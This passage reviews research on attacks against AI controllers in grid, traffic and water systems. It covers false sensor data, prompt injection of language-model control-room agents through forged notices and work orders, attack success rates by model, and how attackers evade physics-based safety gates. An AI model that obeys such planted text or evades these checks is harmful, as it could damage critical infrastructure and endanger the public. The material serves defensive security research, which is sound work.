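Success on the RL2Grid benchmark (Marchesini et al.) is also little evidence that a controller would handle false measurements safely. Some of the benchmark's grids include an "opponent", but it only disconnects lines at random, as a storm might, which tests how the controller handles real damage to the grid.

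### Traffic signals that rely on vehicle reports

Some experimental traffic-signal controllers get their data from radio messages sent by vehicles rather than from detectors in the road. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) tested one in a simulation of a real junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller chose one of eight signal phases based on the queue length in each of eight lanes and how long the first vehicle had waited.

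Their attacker could observe only the signals and one approach to the junction. It used these observations to build a rough copy of the controller, then used the copy to decide how many non-existent vehicles to report in the two lanes of that approach. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds, with up to 10 or 20 false vehicles per lane.

| Condition | Up to 10 per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
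|---|---|---|
| No false reports | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random number of false vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Attacker with a copy of the controller and a view of one approach | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Attacker with a copy and a view of the whole junction | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always reporting the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Fixed-time signals with no AI | 38.9 | 38.9 |

The simplest deliberate attack, always reporting the maximum value, requires no model, observation or skill, yet it caused at least as much delay as the attacks that used a copy of the controller. In a separate comparison, full access to the controller's internals made almost no difference when the attacker could only add vehicles to its own approach. An attacker who could alter every reading in any direction raised the average wait to 56 seconds, but Saleh and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic.

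With up to 10 false vehicles per lane, the average wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the average on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, because the controller gave the attacker's approach too much green time. A motorist could therefore have a selfish reason to do this, without wishing to harm the city.

Still, the false reports only cause delay. They cannot make the controller give green lights to crossing streams of traffic, because all eight phases are conflict-free and a yellow period comes before every change. Even under the stronger attack, drivers waited less than they would have with fixed-time signals. The delay could be serious for an emergency vehicle, but nothing in the experiment caused a collision. For an attacker to cause one at this junction, something other than the learned controller would also have to fail.

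It is unclear how much the result depends on one controller. Saleh and colleagues report repeating the attack on five separately trained controllers, where the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds at the lower limit. But they state in their limitations section that all results come from a single controller. The attack still worked when they changed traffic demand by 20% in either direction. They propose screening the reports for queues that grow impossibly fast, but haven't tested this defence.

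### Attack detectors on a water testbed

The water experiments are older and concern attack detectors rather than controllers. They use data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small but fully working treatment plant built for research. Many such detectors learn to reconstruct normal readings and raise an alarm when the actual readings are too far from the reconstruction. This is the same residual check as before, with a neural network in place of H. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) had already targeted it.

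*ConAML* (2020) assumes an attacker who controls a plant's flow sensors. The false flow readings must satisfy the plant's physical constraints, much as false power readings must be consistent with the grid's measurement matrix H. The attacker could still construct such readings that the learned detector classified as normal.

Poisoning the detector was much harder. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) used ten attacks from the SWaT data to test whether gradual falsification could train detectors that keep learning from new data to accept an attack. In most of the attacks, the false sensor value was far beyond anything in the training data, and even a long search found no way to make the detector accept a large anomaly without also causing false alarms on normal readings. The paper concludes that detectors based on physical processes are harder to manipulate than image classifiers.

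These two results are compatible because getting a plausible reading past a detector once is easier than retraining it to accept an implausible one. In both cases, the measured outcome is whether the alarm sounds. A missed alarm can hide a dangerous change to a pump or a tank, but the attacker still has to make that change.

### How realistic the attacks are

Only the two experiments with learned grid controllers ended with the network outside its limits. The others produced a wrong estimate, a missed alarm or a traffic delay. Both grid-controller experiments ran on simulators, and the controller's choices took effect without an operator's approval. These results show that false measurements can affect more than a model's accuracy, but not how often they would cause physical harm in a network with protection equipment and alert staff, or how well they would work against a safety gate that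 uses its own measurements.

All of this evidence comes from electricity, traffic and water. Gas-pressure and water-temperature sensors can also give false readings, but these numbers can't be applied to gas and heating networks. Pressure in a large gas main and heat in a district network usually change more slowly than power flows do, which gives staff more time to notice a problem but also gives the attacker more time to adjust the false readings.

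Studies differ greatly in how much access they assume an attacker has. Chung and Zhang's attacker has access to the controller's internals and can alter voltage readings across the grid, so their result is best read as a worst case. Someone with that much access might find it easier to send a harmful order directly, although an order from the utility's own AI would attract less suspicion.

Tjhay and colleagues argue that attackers are most likely to target measurements, because utilities keep the AI model on secure computers and protect the systems that carry out its actions. The argument is weaker for measurements sent through SCADA, which also carries commands, so an attacker who can rewrite readings there may be close to rewriting commands too. It is stronger for a field sensor or an outside company's data feed, where an attacker could falsify readings without getting any closer to the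 controls.

The traffic attack is the most believable of the set because the attacker needs the least knowledge. The attacker still needs either a compromised device that reports for a whole approach or several false vehicle identities. Saleh and colleagues don't claim that one properly authenticated car could pose as twenty. The attack also requires a junction with no road detectors to check the reports against.

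A utility could begin its own test with an attacker who controls one sensor or one outside data feed and sends crude false values while the normal data checks are on. If that attack fails, the testers can give the attacker more meters, then knowledge of the measurement matrix H, and finally the model itself. Knowing the stage at which an unsafe command first gets through is more useful to the utility than a success rate for an attacker who starts with all of these.

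## Whether messages can lead language-model operators into unsafe actions

An attacker has to reach a sensor or a data feed to falsify a measurement. Language-model agents also read text, which many people can send to a utility without breaking into anything. If an agent mistakes a sentence in a supplier's notice for an instruction, anyone who can pose as the supplier can influence equipment they have no access to. Experiments in a simulated control room show that messages can influence equipment this way, but provide less clear evidence about how often it would happen in practice and which defences help.

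### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

SCADA software receives a voltage reading as a number in a numeric field, so a false reading can mislead the software but can't give it instructions. A language model receives the owner's rules, the operator's request and the contents of any documents it has opened as a single sequence of text, without such fields, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions. They can also train it to give more weight to text marked as trusted. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this reduces prompt injection without eliminating it, and current models still don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

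Telling the agent to ignore every instruction it finds in a document isn't practical either. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents often have to act on what they read, for example by following a configuration file. Similarly, an agent that prepares switching plans has to follow genuine work orders. To reject a forged one, it needs to know who wrote it and whether that person had the authority to issue it, which the text alone can't establish.

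Planted text can give the agent false information instead of a command, such as that an upgrade has raised the feeder's voltage limit. A filter that searches documents for commands would miss it. An attacker who can exchange several messages with the agent can also persuade it gradually, with messages that each seem reasonable and build trust for a later unsafe request.

*TwinGridShield* (2026) lists texts in a grid control centre that an attacker might alter: equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets, notes attached to alarms, and records that the agent retrieves. One example is a tampered work order with an instruction to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. An attacker could also reach an agent through reports from other agents. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a simulation of robot teams, an agent under attack could pass harmful tasks to teammates that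 the attacker had never contacted. Giving each robot its own call to the language model reduced the spread, but an attacker could still get through using the robots' shared memory.

### A simulated control room under attack

The most direct evidence comes from NRT-Bench, the simulated nuclear control room described earlier. Lee and colleagues at the security firm AIM Intelligence and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed it. The EU AI Act's high-risk category excludes nuclear-specific systems, but a team of agents that reads notices and operates equipment could be built in much the same way for a power grid or a waterworks.

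The team has five roles. A senior reactor operator makes the final decisions, two operators run the reactor and turbine sides, a field operator carries out minor actions, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. In each run, one language model plays all five. The attacker can't write to the team's internal message system and has to use one of the four channels mentioned earlier, which carry messages like these.

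| Channel | Typical message |
|---|---|
| Outsider | Regulatory notice, public inquiry or request for work |
| Someone posing as an insider | Message from management or maintenance |
| Compromised supplier | Vendor advisory or draft change to a procedure |
| Compromised AI assistant | Advice that the operators may consult |

A fixed program determines how much authority an agent's proposed action needs, based on the type of action, the equipment and the state of the plant. The agent can't get around this by describing a major action as routine. The program always rejects some actions, such as bypassing a safety system, and sends other high-impact ones to the rule-based stand-in for a human approver.

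The simulator tracks 14 quantities, such as pressures and temperatures. At every step, it marks each critical safety function, such as core cooling or containment, as intact, degraded or lost. It is much better to count an attack as successful only when a function is lost than to ask another language model whether a reply sounds dangerous.

### How often the plant failed

Lee and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, a language model wrote new attacks against two operator models, adapting each message to the effects of the previous one, which produced 574 valid sessions per operator model. In the second, they replayed 149 recorded sessions word for word against four operator models.

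| Operator model | New attacks that succeeded | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | Not tested | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B (Alibaba) | Not tested | 11.4% |

The four models had similar results under replay, with a gap of only five sessions between the best and the worst, which could easily be chance. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate under replay, did clearly worse than GPT-5.4 mini when the attacker could respond to it. A utility that chose its model by replaying recorded attacks might have picked the more vulnerable of the two.

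Some of the difference between the columns comes from how Lee and colleagues selected the recordings. They dropped sessions with fewer than three attacker messages. Almost all successful attacks took three messages or fewer, so this filter probably removed many of the fastest ones. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't show exactly how much an attacker gains by adapting.

The attacker rarely needed more than three of the ten messages allowed, so a human supervisor who waits for a suspicious pattern to build up may intervene too late.

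### Which messages worked

The recorded attacks fall into four families. The table compares them for the two models that faced both experiments.

| Attack family | GPT-5.4 mini, new | GPT-5.4 mini, replayed | Claude Haiku 4.5, new | Claude Haiku 4.5, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | 37.8% | 22.6% | 54.2% | 16.1% |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 4.9% | 50.3% | 12.2% |
| Urgency | 18.9% | 8.3% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
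| Extracting hidden information | 9.0% | 13.8% | 10.6% | 3.4% |

When the attacker could adapt, posing as a manager, regulator or vendor worked best, followed by gradual escalation. Against GPT-5.4 mini, gradual escalation lost most of its effect under replay. That makes sense, because persuasion depends on responding to what the other side has just said. Each replay result comes from only 29 to 48 sessions, so small differences between them mean little.

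A weakness that is absent from the first models tested can also appear in another. Lee and colleagues say operators are good at resisting attempts to mask a pressure alarm, since new attacks of this type succeeded less than 15% of the time against both models. But when such sessions were replayed with Gemma 4, it failed in 7 of 18.

### Guardrails that helped one model more than the other

NRT-Bench has ten optional guardrails, which are checks between the messages, the agents and the plant. One verifies the sender's signature, another requires a second agent to confirm major actions, and a third requires an agent to cite a procedure. Lee and colleagues compared the attack success rate with no guardrails and with all ten, in sessions that started from either normal operation or a small coolant leak. Each rate comes from about 72 sessions.

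| Start | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, none → all ten | Claude Haiku 4.5, none → all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal | No | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Leak | Yes | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Leak | No | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

Averaged over the four rows, the guardrails cut GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 27.1% to 20.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the same defence can protect one model and harm another. The evidence for harm is weak, because with this number of sessions chance could easily explain both the 2.1-point average rise and the ten-point rise in the top row. A safer conclusion is that the guardrails protected GPT-5.4 mini in some conditions and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no measurable protection. A vendor who tests guardrails with one model therefore can't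 assume they will protect another.

Lee and colleagues offer a possible explanation. The guardrails react to structured output, such as a formal action request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 may have expressed more of its harmful decisions in ordinary prose that the guardrails didn't recognise. If so, a control system should act only on formal requests.

The safety adviser is a clearer case, because it is a language model. With all guardrails on and a normal start, adding the adviser reduced GPT-5.4 mini's failure rate from 20.8% to 1.4%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the adviser running on Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many requests made under false authority, of a type that the adviser running on GPT-5.4 mini vetoed. A utility that replaces the model behind such an adviser should therefore test the adviser again.

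### How far the results carry over

The simulated plant is abstract, and Lee and colleagues say their results concern how agents coordinate under attack rather than reactor physics. Some attacks tried to trick a fixed rule that stood in for the human approver. New attacks of this type succeeded 37.5% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini and 49.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment can't show whether a real supervisor would be harder to fool than this rule, or easier, for example late in a night shift.

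Lee and colleagues also give no failure rate for runs without an attacker. This matters most for the coolant leak, where the plant is already deteriorating and a poor operator could fail without being attacked. GPT-5.4 mini failed in about 17% of new attacks when the plant started in normal operation and 31% when it started with the leak. Some of that increase may be due to the model handling the leak badly rather than to the attacks. Sessions that start from normal operation are better evidence about attacks, because nothing in the plant goes wrong until somebody acts.

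The study ran each model with a single random seed, and the largest guardrail effect comes from one row of the table, so the study calls for repeat runs before anyone relies on the size of that effect. All four models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may resist attacks better. A security firm has a commercial interest in finding that agents need testing, but the simulator determines whether an attack succeeded, and others can repeat the replay.

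### Hostile text in grid, water and traffic systems

An assistant for the Greek transmission grid is an example of an agent with strict limits. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, connected a language model to a digital twin, a computer model of a particular network that predicts an action's effects. The language model can only answer or request one of nine listed tools. A separate program checks each request, limits the number of steps, inserts all the figures in the results, and requires an operator's approval before running three of the tools.

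The test had 118 tasks, of which 14 were hostile. One hostile task planted text in the equipment descriptions that the assistant reads, and others claimed false authority or tried to reuse an old approval. The program enforced its rules in all 1,416 runs across four language models. In the 70 hostile runs of the main test, the attacks led the model to request an unlisted tool 15 times, and the program blocked every request.

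When Mylonas and colleagues removed the approval gate, all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead unapproved. Of these, 36 were ordinary user requests, so the figure mostly shows what happens without a gate.

The three restricted tools only run a simulation or start a forecast, so an attacker who got past the program still couldn't have switched a line. The attacks were fixed, and a script played the operator and approved the proposals, so nobody tested whether a planted message could lead a person to approve something harmful. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, the assistant chose the wrong data, hour or number of records, so it gave real figures that didn't answer the question asked. If a planted message caused the same mistake, it would not break any of the program's rules.

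There is less evidence from water and traffic networks. *WaterAdmin* (2026) uses language-model agents to turn descriptions of community events into operating targets for a water network. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) includes passages from a treatment plant's manual in the prompt that asks a model to propose how much water to drain from a tank and for how long. In both systems, text can influence physical equipment. WaterAdmin's agents choose from a few demand levels rather than writing exact numbers. This should limit the damage from a false event notice, but a wrong level could still leave a district short of water.

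For transport, *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) describes research on attacks against language-model systems as limited. Its tests cover predictions of vehicle movement and lane changes, so they provide little evidence about traffic signals.

### Whether different models can check each other

None of the 149 replayed sessions in NRT-Bench defeated all four models, but 50, or about a third, defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues call the failures "nearly disjoint". They suggest a panel of different models that allows an action only if every member agrees, and calculate that it would have reduced the failure rate on these sessions to zero.

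However, the lack of overlap is about what chance would produce. If the four models failed independently at their measured rates, the expected number of sessions that defeat all of them would be

149 × 0.114 × 0.087 × 0.121 × 0.114 ≈ 0.02.

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table. The observed numbers follow from Lee and colleagues' counts for each model.

| Models defeated | Sessions observed | Sessions expected by chance |
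|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 93.8 |
| One | 37 | 46.0 |
| Two | 11 | 8.4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

The models failed together slightly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A second check would still be valuable if failures were independent, but the data don't show that each model has a separate weakness.

They also don't show that the models have to be different. Lee and colleagues don't report replaying the same sessions twice against the same model. An attack that works once may fail the next time because of randomness in the model's output, so two copies of one model might also fail on different sessions. In the contest on 13 models that CAISI described, many successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt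 Injections?*

In the full results, attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 44 recorded attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. An attacker facing a panel of models could therefore start by finding a message that fools the most robust one, and could then expect a second model to block only 19% to 56% of such attacks. One attack template worked, with small changes, on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

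These figures come from office, coding and web tasks with models from late 2025, and the attackers could see the conversation before they planted their text. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that contestants may have adapted attacks from one model to another, which would exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Even so, the results are evidence against relying on a panel when the attacker knows it exists. In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to leave no sign in the agent's final reply, so a human who reads only that reply would be a poor backup.

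Models make the same mistakes even without an attack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the best model from each vendor may add less diversity than it seems to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

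A veto panel doesn't need a majority, since one correct objection is enough to block an unsafe action. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, which is encouraging for a veto. But every member can also object wrongly. If each of four models blocks 5% of safe actions, and they do so independently, the panel blocks

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

On the feeder, that wastes some solar power. In a water network, blocking a pump start during high demand could itself cause the harm.

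Lee and colleagues did not test a panel of models. Each model operated its own plant, so the study doesn't show whether one model would veto an action that an attacker had persuaded another to propose. By that point, the attacker's story may be part of the record that both models read. Different models also can't correct a false fact if they all get it from the same work order.

A fair test would let the attacker adapt to the whole panel and would count the safe actions the panel blocks. It should also compare the panel with one made of several copies of a single model. If the copies do just as well, the benefit comes from asking more than once, and the utility doesn't need to buy from four vendors.

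## Whether an automatic check stops an unsafe command

A safety gate can calculate what a command would do to the network, whereas a panel of language models judges the command from the text and data it reads. In the usual design for power grids, an agent proposes a command and a separate program tries it on a digital twin before it reaches the equipment. This works well when the twin matches the real grid, but if an attacker falsifies the twin's data, an ordinary gate can approve nearly every unsafe command. A gate with its own meters does much better, though the best-studied example had a serious flaw that only a purpose-built attack revealed.

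### How a physics-based gate decides

The gate in *TwinGridShield* is typical. It handles each proposal in four steps:

1. The agent fills in a fixed form, and the gate rejects anything outside a short list of permitted commands.
2. The gate copies the current estimate of the grid's condition into the twin and applies the command there.
3. It calculates the resulting flows. The grid must stay connected, lines and generators must stay within their limits, and load shedding must stay within a budget.
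4. If every check passes, the gate releases the command. Otherwise it does nothing and gives an operator a list of the limits the command would break.

The physics check ignores the agent's reasons, so wording a forged work order more cleverly doesn't help an attacker. Other gates check whether an action is authorized, not whether it is physically safe. In the assistant for the Greek grid, Mylonas and colleagues make each operator approval valid only once, for one user, session, tool and set of inputs. This prevents anyone from getting approval for a harmless action and using it for a different one, but it doesn't establish that the approved action is safe.

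The *TwinGridShield* experiment used a simulated 14-bus grid and 1,000 proposals, half of them under attack. A random program stood in for the language model. It was set to propose an unsafe command with 84% probability when under attack, and it did so in 421 of the 500 attacked trials. A check of the command's format released all 421 unsafe commands, a filter for suspicious text released 210, and the gate released none.

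The same grid model determined which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the gate blocked. As the paper acknowledges, the finding that no unsafe commands got through therefore shows only that the software follows its own rule.

A second experiment introduced errors into the twin. The gate approved 10% of unsafe commands when the real line ratings were 5% below the twin's, and 30% when they were 20% below. For example, if the twin rates a line at 100 units but the line can carry only 80, the gate will approve a command that loads it to 90. Errors of up to 20% in the measured loads had less effect, with 5.6% of unsafe commands approved. This is partly because random errors in different places cancel out, but an attacker would choose errors that add up.

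### When the gate and the agent share evidence

If a sensor on the feeder reads 1.02 when the line is at 1.04, the agent that proposes the solar release and the gate that checks it both use the same wrong reading. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that the release is safe. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure and measured how often it happens.

Xia built two models of a standard 123-bus feeder with 26 solar systems. One represents the real feeder. The other is the operator's twin, which receives only the measurements and records that a utility would have. A hidden evaluator, a program that neither the agent nor the gate can consult, judges every decision against the first model. A gate therefore can't score well just because its decisions match its own model, as it could in the first *TwinGridShield* experiment.

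Each of the 1,654 requests would lift the output limits on two to five solar systems. Xia sized the requests so that the feeder's highest voltage would end up either just above the 1.05 limit or no more than 1% below it. Requests this close to the limit are the hardest to judge, so a gate would make far fewer mistakes on an ordinary day's mix of requests.

The attacker controls everything the solar systems report through their vendors' cloud services, and knows the operator's model and measurements. This is demanding but plausible, since Xia cites 46 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 in three large vendors' inverters and cloud platforms. Solar reports are a good target because the estimator has few other readings to compare them with. In a typical attack, the largest change to any reported voltage was 0.53%, and the result of the residual test for bad data barely changed.

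The table shows each gate's unsafe-approval rate under this attack and its false-rejection rate (the share of safe requests it blocks) when there is no attack.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Twin alone | 100% | 2% |
| Twin with bad-data test (the ordinary gate) | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
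| Ordinary gate that asks the solar systems again | 94% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate that compares its estimate with independent meters | 58% | 4% |
| New gate, which uses independent meters and a trial release | 3.1% | 22% |

The ordinary gate is accurate when its data is correct, and it approved only 3% of unsafe requests when there was no attack. Making it stricter doesn't protect it, because an attacker who knows the margin aims just inside it. Asking the solar systems again doesn't help either, because the attacker sends the same false values. The gate's accuracy also depends on which reports the attacker can change. It approved 39% of unsafe requests when the attacker controlled only the reports from the systems making the request.

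### How independent meters change the answer

The new gate reads four of the utility's smart meters, which the attacker can't alter. Checking whether the meters disagree with the estimate still let through 58% of unsafe requests. Suppose the true voltage at one point is 1.036 and the release will add 0.018. The attacker lowers the estimate to 1.030, so the twin predicts 1.048 and approves the release. A meter there reads about 1.036, but the gap of 0.006 is only about twice the meter's typical error, which is too small to prove that anything is wrong.

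The new gate ignores the gap and repeats the safety calculation from the meter's reading:

1.036 + 0.018 = 1.054, which is above 1.05.

It therefore rejects the request without having to decide whether there has been an attack.

The new gate reads the meters where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise, which depends mostly on the request itself. If it instead read the meters where the estimate shows the highest voltage, the attacker could lower the estimate at the most dangerous point and keep that meter off the list. Xia found that choosing meters by estimated voltage raised unsafe approvals from 3.2% to 15%.

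Finally, the gate can carry out a quarter or half of the release as a trial and compare the actual rise with the predicted one. The trial is meant to catch errors in the utility's own records, and it did almost nothing against false solar reports.

With all of this in place, the new gate approved 3.1% of the 147 unsafe requests in the attack set (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 7.3%). It approved none of the 35 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, while the ordinary gate approved 83% of them.

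### What it costs to block safe commands

The new gate's 22% false-rejection rate comes mainly from meter error. With the meter check alone, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would end 0.75% to 1% below it. If one safe request in ten came as close to the limit as Xia's, and the gate rejected almost none of the others, it would block about 2% of all safe requests.

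With more meters, the gate approves fewer unsafe requests but rejects more safe ones, because each meter adds another chance for an error to push a reading past the limit. With one meter, the new gate approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2% and rejected 37%. More accurate meters lower both rates, so a utility may gain more from replacing a few inaccurate meters than from reading many.

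Wrongly blocking a release of solar power wastes energy. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, measured this waste for a gate that checks the messages between a forecaster, an estimator and a dispatching agent. The errors came from the agents, not the measurements. Over 16 simulated days, both the gate and a filter that adjusts every action without looking for errors kept every voltage within limits. The filter wasted 50.0 MWh of renewable energy, the gate 32.7 MWh, and a controller with perfect information 30.0 MWh. Several simpler detectors did almost as well as the gate. Messages that were out of date but consistent with each other mostly went undetected.

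Blocking commands can also be dangerous when the grid is already in trouble. In *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a small simulated grid started with overloaded lines that took several actions to relieve. A check that accepted only commands that left no line overloaded blocked every first step, and the grid recovered in none of 21 runs. The grid recovered in all 21 when the check also accepted commands that made partial progress.

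Measuring partial progress by total overload can hide a worsening line. If two lines are each 10 units over their limits and a command changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 but one line's overload nearly doubles. The best gate that used the total allowed recovery in only 9 of 21 runs. Zhou and colleagues' gate checks each line separately, blocking any new overload and any growth of more than about 5% per step in an existing one. Eight steps of 5% growth could still increase an overload by almost half (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48). In their threat model, an attacker can rewrite everything the language model reads but not the simulator's data, so the 21 successes don't cover a shared-evidence failure.

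### Why the same readings did less inside the estimator

A utility might prefer to feed the four independent readings into its existing state estimation instead of building a new gate. Xia tested this with identical readings and adjusted both methods to reject about the same share of safe requests. The direct check then approved 8.4% of unsafe requests and the estimator 31.9%. (The direct check's figure is higher than before because Xia loosened it to reject fewer safe requests.)

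In state estimation, four honest meters have to compete with dozens of false solar reports of similar accuracy, and the best fit is a compromise. In the typical case the meters moved the estimate only 16% of the way back towards the truth. With the feeder's numbers, that correction would give

1.02 + 0.16 × (1.04 − 1.02) ≈ 1.023.

Adding the release of 0.02 gives 1.043, and the estimator's gate approves. The direct check adds 0.02 to the meter's 1.04 and rejects.

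With a suitable, much lower weight on the solar reports, the estimator's unsafe-approval rate fell to 10.4%, which is not clearly different from the direct check's. But someone has to choose in advance which data to distrust. When only one company's solar reports were false, the adjusted estimator beat the direct check by about 8 percentage points because it could use the other companies' honest reports.

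### Attacks aimed at the new gate

These attacks were all designed to beat the ordinary gate. Xia next let the attacker choose, from a pool of 18 attacks, the one most likely to beat each gate. The attacker knew the gate's rules and which meters it would read, but not the readings. Xia settled the method on existing cases, then ran it on 300 new ones, 143 of which were unsafe. The attacks chosen for the new gate got 87% of unsafe requests past it.

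The flaw was in the predicted rise. Imagine a solar farm that can produce 1,000 kW, which the operator has limited to 200 kW, and a request to release another 600 kW. The twin took the output that the farm reported, added the request and capped the total at 1,000 kW. If the attacker makes the farm report 700 kW, the twin reasons that only 300 kW more is possible, so it predicts half the true rise. With a true voltage of 1.038 and a true rise of 0.020, the gate calculates

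1.038 + 0.010 = 1.048

and approves. The voltage goes to 1.058. The meter was honest, but the number added to it was false.

The trial release doesn't reveal the error, because half the request is 300 kW, which fits under the cap even with the false report, and so the predicted and actual rises match. The error appears only during the full release.

Xia's repair started from the limit the operator had set rather than the output the farm reported. The operator knows the farm is held to 200 kW, so the twin predicts a rise for the full 600 kW whatever output the farm reports. With untampered data, this changed the predicted rise by at most 0.004%. When Xia let the attacker choose again, 20% of unsafe requests got through. Using the same four readings inside the estimator let 78% through, or 36% if the estimator gave the solar reports less weight.

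A fixed test that only replayed the original attack would have missed the flaw. That attack lowered the estimated voltage but left the predicted rise almost correct. The new gate uses a meter reading instead of the estimated voltage, so the rate would have stayed near 3% however often the test was run. The false output reports exposed the flaw because the gate still took the output figure from the solar farm.

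The repaired gate's 20% isn't an upper limit either, because an attacker with a larger pool might find more attacks that work. Xia had expected at least 90% of the remaining attacks to move the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% did. The rest exploited finer details, such as the voltages at which inverters change their behaviour. The requests that still got through were mostly minor violations, since attacks aimed at the repaired gate succeeded on only 1.7% of requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%.

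### Wrong records

The gate can also fail without an attacker. A distribution line usually has three live conductors, called phases, each with its own voltage. If the utility's records list a solar system on the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. Independent meters only partly fix this, because the gate uses the same records to match each meter to a phase.

With such errors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new gate 12%. The trial release helped because it can show that the voltage isn't responding as predicted. The new gate also rejected 30% of safe requests in these cases. Xia counts these rejections as correct warnings that the model is wrong, but an operator who needs the power may disagree.

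### Language models in the proposer's seat

Up to this point, it made no difference who proposed the requests, because every gate judged the same ones. Xia then gave the decision to three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models could use tools to run the estimator and the twin, read up to 12 smart meters and make a trial release. Xia expected them to fail like the ordinary gate, because they had the same false estimate.

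None of the models' decisions caused a violation in 174 unsafe requests under false data. The models read the independent meters in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to, detected that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the request. For comparison, Xia ran a simple program that relied on the estimate. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended in a violation with no gate in place.

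| Condition | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Trusting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False data, two kinds of attack | 0 of 58 | 0 of 58 | 0 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| False data with an injected note | 2 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Wrong phase records | 4 of 23 | 1 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 13 of 23 |

The injected note, a single sentence, claimed to come from the company managing the solar systems and said verification wasn't required. After reading it, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without checking a meter, a precaution it had otherwise chosen to take. Sonnet did check, but it took all 12 readings at the solar systems making the request rather than where the twin predicted the largest rise. The numbers are small, and the attacker didn't adapt to how the models checked.

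Writing the new gate's rules into the prompt didn't reliably help. When the phase records were wrong, violations fell from 4 to 1 but rose from 1 to 4 and from 0 to 2. These differences could easily be due to chance. A program that followed the written rules exactly caused 6 violations in the same 23 requests, because rules simple enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

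The gate itself did better. Applied to the models' decisions, it blocked all three violations that followed the note and four of the five that came from wrong phase records. It also held back little additional power, because the models were already cautious. On safe requests with accurate data, they released only 68% to 76% of the power requested, while the trusting program with the gate applied released 96%.

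### Why making the check compulsory changed little

If a model can be persuaded to skip a safety check, the natural remedy is to require the check. Xia tested this by giving Haiku and Sonnet the new gate as a tool. In one version, using it was optional. In the other, the grid carried out a release only if the gate had approved it with exactly the same limits. Two simple programs handled the same requests. The table shows the number of violations among 164 unsafe requests.

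| Proposer | Check optional | Check compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Program that submits only approved releases | 11 | 11 |
| Program that never uses the check | 72 | 0 |

When the check was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, so requiring it could barely increase its use. Nearly all their violations came from releases that the check had wrongly approved. The slightly higher numbers in the compulsory column could be due to chance.

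Most of the gate's mistakes involved wrong phase records and a small trial release. After a quarter-size trial, 44 of the 135 releases that the gate approved for the models were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size trial.

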